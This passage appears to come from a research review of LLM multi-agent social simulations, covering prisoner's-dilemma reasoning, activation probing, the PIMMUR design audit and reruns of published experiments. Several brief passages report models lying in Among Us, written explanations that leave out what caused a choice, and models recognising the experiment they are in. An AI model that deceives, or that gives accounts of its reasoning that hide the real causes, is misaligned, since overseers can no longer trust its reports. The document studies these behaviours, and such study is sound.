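The models' explanations also correlated with their moves. After a defection, OpenAI's models retaliated 76% of the time when their explanation discussed the opponent's strategy, and never when it didn't. Payne and Alloui-Cros conclude that the reasoning produces the decision.

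This correlation is weaker evidence than it looks. One of the two classifiers counted any response to the opponent's behaviour as modelling the opponent, including explanations such as "they defected, so I will defect". An agent that retaliates will naturally mention what it is retaliating against. The prompt could also have caused both the explanation and the move, without either affecting the other.

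The study's best evidence that a model's reasoning affects its moves is a mistake by Gemini. In one match with a 75% chance of ending after each round, Gemini calculated an expected length of 4 rounds, when the correct figure was 1.33. It then cooperated, which it almost never did in that tournament. If the wrong number led to the unusual move, the reasoning had an effect. But Gemini's explanation also names tit-for-tat and repeats the standard arguments for it, so the model may have settled on a familiar strategy first and then produced a number to justify it. Researchers could test this by correcting the number in the text and letting the model continue from there. A switch to defection would show that the calculation mattered.

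A model's written reasons can also leave out what caused its choice. In Weng and colleagues' conformity experiment, Qwen2 72B rarely mentioned the group's influence when asked why it had changed its answers. Tirapongprasert and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which reasoning models settled on a decision early in their reasoning, and the text that followed had little influence on the answer.

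In their own experiment, the text seems to have mattered more. They interrupted the model after every sentence of its reasoning and asked it to identify the opponent and choose a move. The table gives the results before any reasoning and after all of it.

| Opponent | Correctly identified: before | After | Probability of the best move: before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperates | 2% | 88% | 27% | 83% |
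| Always defects | 91% | 96% | 34% | 94% |
| Random | 0% | 26% | 32% | 87% |
| Grim trigger | 10% | 21% | 41% | 88% |
| Tit-for-tat | 49% | 51% | 71% | 35% |

The model typically settled on a move only after writing 98% of its reasoning. Its beliefs about the opponent settled earlier, and changes in belief predicted later changes in the intended move better than the reverse. Removing a single sentence also shifted the model's predictions for later sentences. The reasoning therefore affected the choice, but not always for the better. Against tit-for-tat, it halved the chance of a good move. The results for the random opponent show that a good move doesn't require a correct belief, because the model tended to defect when unsure and defecting is best against random play.

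### Looking inside the model

A model's activations, its internal numbers, may reveal what its written reasoning leaves out. Tirapongprasert and colleagues used the Jacobian lens, a tool that estimates which words the activations at a given point would push the model to produce later. In one game against tit-for-tat, "exploit" appeared in the lens's output 605 tokens (words or parts of words) before it appeared in the text. In 74% of all rounds, the lens's output included words about exploitation that never appeared in the written reasoning.

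The criterion behind that percentage is loose. The researchers recorded the 20 most likely words at every position in a long text, so a related word had many chances to appear. The differences between opponents are more informative. Words about exploitation appeared in about 23% of text segments against the opponent that always cooperates and 14% against the one that always defects, which is consistent with the fact that only the first can be exploited.

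Still, a model that only imitates texts about the prisoner's dilemma would probably also associate a trusting opponent with exploitation. Reading activations shows that information is present. Altering them can show whether the model uses it, but Tirapongprasert and colleagues did not do this. Golechha and Garriga-Alonso found internal features that tracked deception in Among Us but could not reduce lying by adjusting them, so a feature that predicts behaviour well may not control it.

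### The dispute over what strategy is

People who accept all these results can still disagree about whether the models have strategies. Payne and Alloui-Cros consider models that adapt to opponents and time horizons to be strategic actors. The philosopher Daniel Dennett's intentional stance supports a similar position. Taillandier and colleagues describe it as treating something as an agent with beliefs and desires in order to predict it, without requiring that its machinery contain them. On this view, it does not matter whether a model learned to adapt by reading about games, as many human players did.

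Others see a model as playing the role of a strategist. An actor can play a ruthless general convincingly without wanting to win a war, and a new script would give the character different goals. This view is close to Vezhnevets and colleagues' account, in which an agent chooses its actions by considering what a person like its character would do in such a situation. The objection to calling this strategy is that the agent's aims come from the prompt and last only as long as the prompt sustains them.

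A third position is that behaviour alone cannot show whether an agent is acting strategically or imitating familiar patterns. Taillandier and colleagues warn that confusing plausible behaviour with the right mechanism leads to simulations that fail when conditions change. They write about models of human societies, but the same argument applies to claims about agents' strategies.

The positions lead to different expectations when an agent enters a new situation. Suppose an agent has bargained well in many simulated markets, and a hospital wants it to negotiate medicine prices.

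- If adaptive play is all that strategy requires, the agent should continue to bargain well, provided that its earlier tests included similar incentives.
- If it plays a role, its behaviour should depend on how negotiators for hospitals usually behave in its training text. It might give in early because the story is about caring for patients, although the payoffs are the same as before.
- If the mechanism decides, no prediction is safe until researchers know whether the agent worked out what the other side stood to gain or reused moves that had suited markets.

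The role-play view explains GPT-4's behaviour among friends and why one sentence made three of Pal and colleagues' models defect. It explains GPT-5 less well, because GPT-5 kept responding to its partner after that sentence and defected in the last round without a story hinting that it should. Defenders could reply that GPT-5 was playing the role of a game theorist, but they would then need to say what behaviour would be evidence against their view. A stable goal should persist when a model changes character, as long as the stated payoffs stay the same.

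Testing the mechanism view requires an experiment that the other two views do not need. Researchers would change the model's internal estimate of its opponent from "always defects" to "plays tit-for-tat", without changing the prompt, and see whether the model starts to cooperate. Tirapongprasert and colleagues suggest a related intervention, deleting concepts such as punishment from the activations at the moment the model settles on a belief.

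## How many reported findings survive a stricter experimental design?

Researchers have rerun only a few multi-agent simulations under stricter conditions, so the percentage of findings that would survive is unknown. The broadest evidence comes from *The PIMMUR Principles*, which checked the designs of 576 studies and reran five experiments. Four of the five effects shrank under a stricter design, and one held up. The design checks cover far more studies than the reruns but are weaker evidence, because a flawed design can still produce a correct result.

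### Six requirements

The auditors first read 39 papers and listed the faults they kept finding. They turned these into six principles whose initials spell PIMMUR, preregistered a plan for the full audit, and then judged every study by fixed rules.

| Principle | A study passes if | Share passing |
|---|---|---|
| Profile | agents differ in background, personality, role or similar | 85.4% |
| Interaction | one agent's output affects another agent | 92.6% |
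| Memory | agents keep information from one round to the next | 83.5% |
| Minimal control | the prompt does not steer agents towards the result | 46.7% |
| Unawareness | at most two of six models can identify the experiment from its prompt | 37.7% |
| Realism | the researchers compare the outcome with data about people | 36.1% |

Only 14 studies (2.4%) met all six criteria, and 91.1% failed at least one. The remaining 6.5% failed none outright but left out information the auditors needed. The auditors excluded cases with missing information from the pass rates, which they call upper bounds because unpublished prompts may be flawed.

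Passing all six is hard, since a study with an independent 90% chance of meeting each principle would meet all of them only 53% of the time. The 91.1% also includes harmless failures alongside serious ones. A study of a game played once automatically fails on memory, even though the players have nothing to remember. Realism matters for claims about people, and the auditors exempt research that is only about how a group of machines behaves. Yet their sample includes simulations of poker and other purely competitive games, none of which passed on realism.

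Of the eight studies of open-ended societies (simulations like Smallville) with enough information, seven (87.5%) passed on unawareness but none passed on realism, which is an unusual combination. Both results are probably because researchers run these simulations to see what happens, without a single hypothesis that a model could guess or a particular human result to compare with.

### Recognising the experiment

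To test whether models were unaware of the experiment they were in, the auditors gave six models from 2026 each experiment's original instructions. They then told each model to forget those instructions, asked whether the design replicated a known social experiment, and had it name the phenomenon under study. The models were right in 65.2% of cases. Claude Sonnet 5 recognised the fewest experiments (60.4%) and Gemini 3.7 Flash the most (72.0%).

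Recognition depended heavily on the subject. Models identified 95.2% of bargaining games and 91.2% of games about public goods and shared resources, but only 8.3% of simulations of crowd movement. This is a particular problem for research on cooperation, which relies on famous games.

In the first review of 39 papers, older models such as GPT-4o recognised 50.8% of the experiments. The auditors conclude that this problem grows as models improve. That is plausible, but the figures for older and newer models come from different sets of papers. Giving both generations the same prompts would show whether the auditors are right.

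An agent's recognition of an experiment may affect its behaviour, but recognition alone does not show that it did. The auditors' question suggests the answer by asking about replication, and a model that can name an experiment when asked may not think of it while playing. Even if it does, it might have made the same choice anyway. The dispute over the naming game was also about whether a model that knows about a game acts on that knowledge. Researchers could measure the effect by naming the experiment in one version of the prompt, disguising it in another and keeping everything else the same.

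Research with people gives some reason to worry that knowledge of a hypothesis can affect the results. The auditors cite a 1959 study by the psychologist Martin Orne, in which the expected effect appeared only among participants who could state the experimenter's hypothesis. They suggest removing that knowledge altogether by running agents on models trained only on old texts. Training data that ended in 1930 could not describe an experiment from the 1950s, though it would also contain nothing about social media.

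### Steering in the prompt

The auditors also asked the six models whether each prompt contained instructions that pushed agents towards the desired result. On average, the models flagged 50.6% of prompts, but their rates differed widely. GPT-5.6 Terra flagged 72.0%, while Gemini 3.7 Flash flagged only 26.9%.

Two of the auditors judged 33 of the simulations themselves and compared their verdicts with the models'. They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance:

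κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. The average was 0.49, with individual models between 0.24 and 0.61. If a person and a model each flagged half of the prompts, a kappa of 0.49 would mean they agreed on about 75% of them. When three language models voted on which papers belonged in the audit, their decisions matched people's with a kappa of 0.91.

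Many of the disagreements were over prompts that gave an agent a personality trait. The models tended to flag these prompts, but the human judges considered traits a legitimate way to make agents differ. The true share of steering prompts may therefore be lower than 50.6%, and the pass rate for minimal control may not be an upper bound. For the recognition results, three language models decided whether each answer was right, and the auditors report no human check of those decisions.

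### Five experiments run again

The auditors then reran five published experiments, first with the original design and then with a stricter one.

| Experiment | Main change | Original design | Stricter design |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fake news | No instruction to show confirmation bias | 56.1% believe it | 32.8% believe it |
| Social balance | Agents infer relationships from conversation | 60.7% of groups balanced | 34.4% of groups balanced |
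| Telephone game | No instruction to be accurate | Message changes slowly | Message changes faster |
| Herd behaviour | Discussion replaces a list of others' answers | More switching | Less switching |
| Network growth | Agents meet instead of seeing friend counts | A few agents have many friends | Much the same |

The fake news result is the clearest. In *From Skepticism to Acceptance* (2024), the prompt told agents to show confirmation bias by favouring information that fitted their beliefs. The auditors ran 30 agents on GPT-3.5 for 20 rounds and gave the false story to two of them. Deleting the instruction reduced the share of believers by 23.3 percentage points (95% confidence interval 11.5 to 35.1). With reworded prompts, the gap was 16.1 points. The published *P* value of 0.011 does not match its test statistic and should be about 0.0004, but the difference is significant either way.

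The auditors say that convergence on the false belief "largely collapsed" without the instruction. About a third of the agents still ended up believing the story, so the instruction accounts for a large part of the spread, but not all. The story's content also mattered. When it concerned hurricanes at the equator, agents used basic geography to reject it, and in nearly all simulations without the instruction, every agent disbelieved it within five rounds.

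The social balance experiment tests the psychologist Fritz Heider's theory that people tend to like their friends' friends and their enemies' enemies. In *Large Language Models Can Achieve Social Balance* (2024), each prompt stated how three individuals felt about one another and asked whether the agent's new opinion of one of them would be positive or negative. Agents often cited Heider's theory in their reasoning, which is better evidence that they recognised the experiment than an answer given afterwards, but does not prove that the theory determined their choices.

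In the stricter version, agents talked to one another, had to work out who liked whom, and described their opinions in their own words, which a program then classified as positive or negative. When the auditors introduced their principles separately, the change meant to keep agents from recognising the theory had the largest effect, 26 percentage points. But that change also removed the information about who liked whom, and agents cannot balance relationships they do not know about. A fairer test of recognition would disguise the theory while still giving agents this information.

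Some tendency towards balance may also have survived. The auditors started ten runs from each of the 64 possible patterns of liking and disliking among three agents. Their definition of balance requires both members of each pair to feel the same way, so only 5 of the 64 patterns (8%) are balanced. Groups in the stricter version therefore ended balanced about four times as often as they started balanced. A general tendency to like others could explain this, since three mutual friends count as balanced. The auditors also found that agents who befriended two mutual enemies usually kept both friendships, which Heider's theory does not predict.

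In the telephone game, 15 agents pass a message along a chain. The original prompt asked them to do so "as accurately as possible". Without those words, the message's similarity to the original fell by an extra 0.011 per retelling, or about 0.15 over the chain, on a scale where 1 means identical in meaning. The auditors found no significant difference between agents without the accuracy instruction and agents told to be inaccurate, but the estimated difference was 0.044 and its margin of error was too wide to show that the two groups behave alike. It is also debatable which prompt is more natural, since people who pass on a message usually try to get it right.

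In the original herd behaviour experiment, from *Herd Behavior* (2025), a single agent read a list of other agents' answers to a multiple-choice question. When the auditors replaced the list with a discussion, the agent switched to the others' answer less often. They report an odds ratio of 1.54, but it is unclear what this number compares, because the regression described in their methods has no term for the experimental design.

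The two versions may also measure different things, since a discussion can contain arguments as well as social pressure. The auditors object that the experimenter fixes the list in advance, but Asch did the same with his actors' answers, and with good reason, since it let him control exactly what each participant faced.

### The result that held up

*Emergence of Scale-Free Networks in Social Interactions among Large Language Models* (2023) studied how a network of friends grows. Agents joined one at a time, saw how many friends each existing member had, and chose whom to befriend. In such networks, a few members often collect a very large number of friends, and the share of members with *k* friends falls roughly as

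share with *k* friends ∝ *k*^(−α)

The auditors hid the friend counts from newcomers. Each newcomer instead talked with every existing member, wrote a one-sentence impression of each and chose up to three friends. Members with ten times as many friends were about 79 times rarer under the original design (exponent α = 1.90) and 136 times rarer under the new one (α = 2.13). The difference between the exponents was not significant, and neither network departed detectably from a power law.

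The broad spread of friendships therefore survived, but the usual explanation, that newcomers prefer members who already have many friends, may not hold. The redesigned agents did not see friend counts, so they may instead have chosen members who seemed likeable. The test was also small. It used 300 agents, which takes about 45,000 conversations under the new design, while the original's 2,500 agents would take over 3 million.

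The auditors chose these five experiments because each broke a principle, was said to resemble human behaviour and came with complete code, so they do not give a failure rate for the field. The experiments also used older models, such as GPT-3.5 and Llama 3 70B, while the recognition rates come from 2026 models.

### When one model writes everyone's lines

Separate agents can produce a conversation between simulated people, or one model can write the whole scene. Zhou, Su and colleagues (2024) compared the two methods in *Is This the Real Life? Is This Just Fantasy?*. The single model knew every character's goals and secrets, while each separate agent knew only its own. The models they tested are now old, but giving one model every character's private information is a design flaw regardless of the model used.

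A single model writing both characters did better at achieving their goals than two separate agents. Suppose a seller will accept anything above 40 and a buyer will pay up to 60. A model that knows both limits can have the characters agree on 50 in their second sentence. Two separate agents have to find out whether a deal is possible, and each has a reason to hide its limit. The single model's negotiation looks like social skill, although neither character had to learn anything about the other.

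A simulation in which a single model writes every agent's part can overstate how well separate agents would cooperate when each has private information. Researchers can test for this by giving separate agents access to one another's private information. If these agents then succeed as often as the single model, the missing information caused the gap.

### Small changes to the design

Even when a simulation avoids these faults, its results may depend on details that its designers consider trivial. Ye, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits*, tested this with a ten-round prisoner's dilemma that used the payoffs from the first section. They told each agent to be strategic and maximise its payoff, wrote these instructions as a paragraph, a bulleted list or a table, and ran each version 30 times.

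GPT-5.2 agents playing each other cooperated 76 percentage points less with the bulleted list than with the paragraph. The largest gap between formats was 77 points in Claude Haiku 4.5, 36 in Gemini 2.5 Flash and 1 in DeepSeek V3.2.

Against a partner that always cooperates, agents with the table earned 2.00 points more per round than agents with the paragraph. A player can earn only 3 or 5 points against this partner, so the agents with the table must have defected almost every time and those with the paragraph must have cooperated almost every time. The same model could therefore appear cooperative or selfish depending on the layout of its instructions, which is a reason to distrust model rankings based on a single prompt.

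Other details mattered less. Changing how the prompt displayed the game's history usually shifted cooperation by less than ten points. Describing the game in moral terms made agents more cooperative.

In a second simulation, 100 agents with fixed views on regulating AI posted on a social network. Ye and colleagues measured how strongly agents tended to interact with others of similar views, with 0 meaning no tendency. When they gave agents slightly more like-minded neighbours at the start, the final value rose from 0.14 to 0.25. When they showed agents ten posts instead of five, it rose from 0.25 to 0.28. The size of the agents' memory made no significant difference.

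A simulation may be working properly even if its results change with its setup. For example, people with more like-minded neighbours should form a stronger echo chamber. Ye and colleagues therefore ask researchers to state their claim first, then separate the changes that should affect the result from those that should not. If the result holds only in some kinds of network, the claim needs a narrower scope, but if it depends on whether the prompt uses bullets, it may be an artefact of the prompt.

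They recommend stronger audits for stronger claims, with a few checks for a study that generates hypotheses, more for one that explains why something happens, and the most for one meant to guide policy. One objection is the number of runs this can require. Suppose a team tests four models on a simulation with five design choices, each with three options, and runs each version 30 times. Trying every combination would take 29,160 runs. Changing one choice at a time would take 1,320, but it would miss cases where two changes matter only together.

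### Testing a proposed mechanism

A stable result can still have the wrong explanation. Liu, Shang and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Causal Mechanisms with Generative Agent-Based Models*, propose testing an explanation by adding it to the simulation and comparing the outcome with an otherwise identical run. They first adjust the simulation until the relevant actions can occur and the outcome has room to move in both directions. They then write the proposed mechanism as a sentence, predict its effect and add it to every agent's profile:

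effect = average of (outcome with the sentence − outcome without it)

Both runs in each pair use the same model and background text. The average covers several models and wordings of the sentence, so the result does not depend on a single wording.

One of their simulations is a version of Schelling's segregation model, set in an American neighbourhood of 32 homes in the mid-twentieth century. With no sentence added to the prompt, the rate at which white households left was 2.4 percentage points per half-year higher than the rate for Black households. Adding a sentence saying that the family would rather not live where most neighbours are "not your own kind" raised this gap to 6.0 points. A sentence about wanting children to grow up among different kinds of people lowered it to 0.7.

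Across four simulations, 12 of 23 sentences had an effect in the predicted direction, with a 90% confidence interval that excluded zero. If no sentence had any effect, about one would pass this test by chance. Some of the 12 results are unsurprising. Telling agents to take the option that leaves them the most credits made them contribute to a common fund 78.6 percentage points less often, which mostly shows that they follow instructions.

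The method is more informative when it traces how a sentence in the prompt changes the group's behaviour. Liu and colleagues tested whether generosity spreads between agents, as experiments suggest it does between people. Telling agents that they tend to do what people around them were doing raised average contributions by 1.76 credits. But contributions were already 1.6 credits higher in the first round, before any agent had seen what the others did, so most of the increase cannot have come from imitation. A researcher who looked only at the totals would have wrongly concluded that generosity had spread widely from agent to agent.

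In another simulation, telling agents to say what they really think lengthened the average discussion from 2.5 to 6.2 speaking turns but did not make the group's opinions more extreme. In a third, agents who were told that they would pay to make a point punished others far more often but contributed to the common fund slightly less often.

Contributions still depended on how the agents' profiles were written. Different ways of saying that an agent dislikes earning less than others shifted contributions in opposite directions. A sentence about matching others' contributions lost about two thirds of its effect when Liu and colleagues moved it from the end of the profile to near the beginning. They limit their conclusions to the simulations they tested and recommend using the method to choose which explanations to test on people.

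### Are simulations evidence about people?

Larooij and Törnberg (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Solve the Problems of Agent-Based Modeling?*, doubt that researchers have validated these simulations well enough to learn about people from them. Many studies rely on judges' opinions that the agents are believable. Ye and colleagues summarise the broader worry that language models make agents more realistic but bring new uncertainty, including cultural biases and random variation.

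Simulations also need to match how much people differ from one another, not just the average person. Wu, Peng and colleagues (2026) reviewed 21 studies in *LLM-Based Social Simulations Require a Boundary* and found that most compared their results with real data, but fewer than half checked how much agents differed from one another. Most of those that checked found less variation than among people. In a number-guessing game, for example, GPT-4 favoured the same popular numbers as people but rarely chose any others.

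The sociologist Mark Granovetter's model of riots illustrates why this matters. Suppose ten people are in a square, and each joins a riot once enough others have.

| Number of others each person waits for | Average | People who riot |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8, 9 | 4.5 | 10 |
| 4 for five people, 5 for the other five | 4.5 | 0 |

Suppose one person in a crowd will riot alone, a second will join once one person is rioting, a third once two are, and so on. The first person starts, and eventually everyone joins. If each person instead waited for the average number of others, nobody would start. A simulation could therefore match the average exactly and still predict calm where there would be a riot. For this reason, Wu and colleagues advise researchers whose agents vary too little to claim only broad patterns, not exact outcomes.

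The best-known evidence in favour of simulated people comes from Park, Zou and colleagues (2024), in *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People*. They interviewed 1,052 Americans for about two hours each and built an agent from each transcript. On a large social survey, the agents reproduced people's answers 85% as accurately as the people reproduced their own two weeks later. This score is the agent's accuracy divided by the person's own consistency, so if someone repeats 80% of their answers, an agent that matches 68% of that person's answers scores 85%.

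This is a much stricter test than Smallville's, because it compares each agent with a particular person. But it tests individual answers rather than interactions such as persuading one another, forming friendships or settling on norms. An agent may correctly predict how a person votes and still be wrong about how that person would react to an angry neighbour.

*LLM Social Simulations Are a Promising Research Method*, by Anthis and colleagues, argues for continuing this research. It treats the known problems, including sycophancy and lack of variety, as solvable, for instance by giving models more detail about the people they simulate or training them on social science data. For now, it claims only that simulations are useful for pilot studies and exploration, and that wider use depends on further progress. A bad prediction does little harm if researchers use it only to choose which experiment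 to run with people.

Another objection would apply even if the agents were perfectly lifelike. Zeng, Brown and Rounsevell (2025) argue in *Too Human to Model* that a model is useful because it leaves things out. Schelling's households have one preference, so it is easy to see why they segregate. Agents with life stories and pages of conversation may be more realistic, but the simulated town is then as hard to explain as a real one. Richer interviews might satisfy critics who want more accurate agents but make this problem worse. The problem matters less for forecasting what people will do than for explaining why they do it.

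Anthis and colleagues' optimism and Larooij and Törnberg's doubts lead to different predictions about groups, which researchers could test. They could interview several hundred people, build an agent from each, and assign the real people and their agents to matching groups. Each group would discuss a question or share a common fund, and the researchers would publish the simulated results before the real groups met. If simulating individuals accurately is enough to simulate a group, the simulation should predict which groups agree and which fall out. It should also do better than a simple forecast from members' answers before the meeting, because otherwise the simulated conversations add nothing to the prediction.
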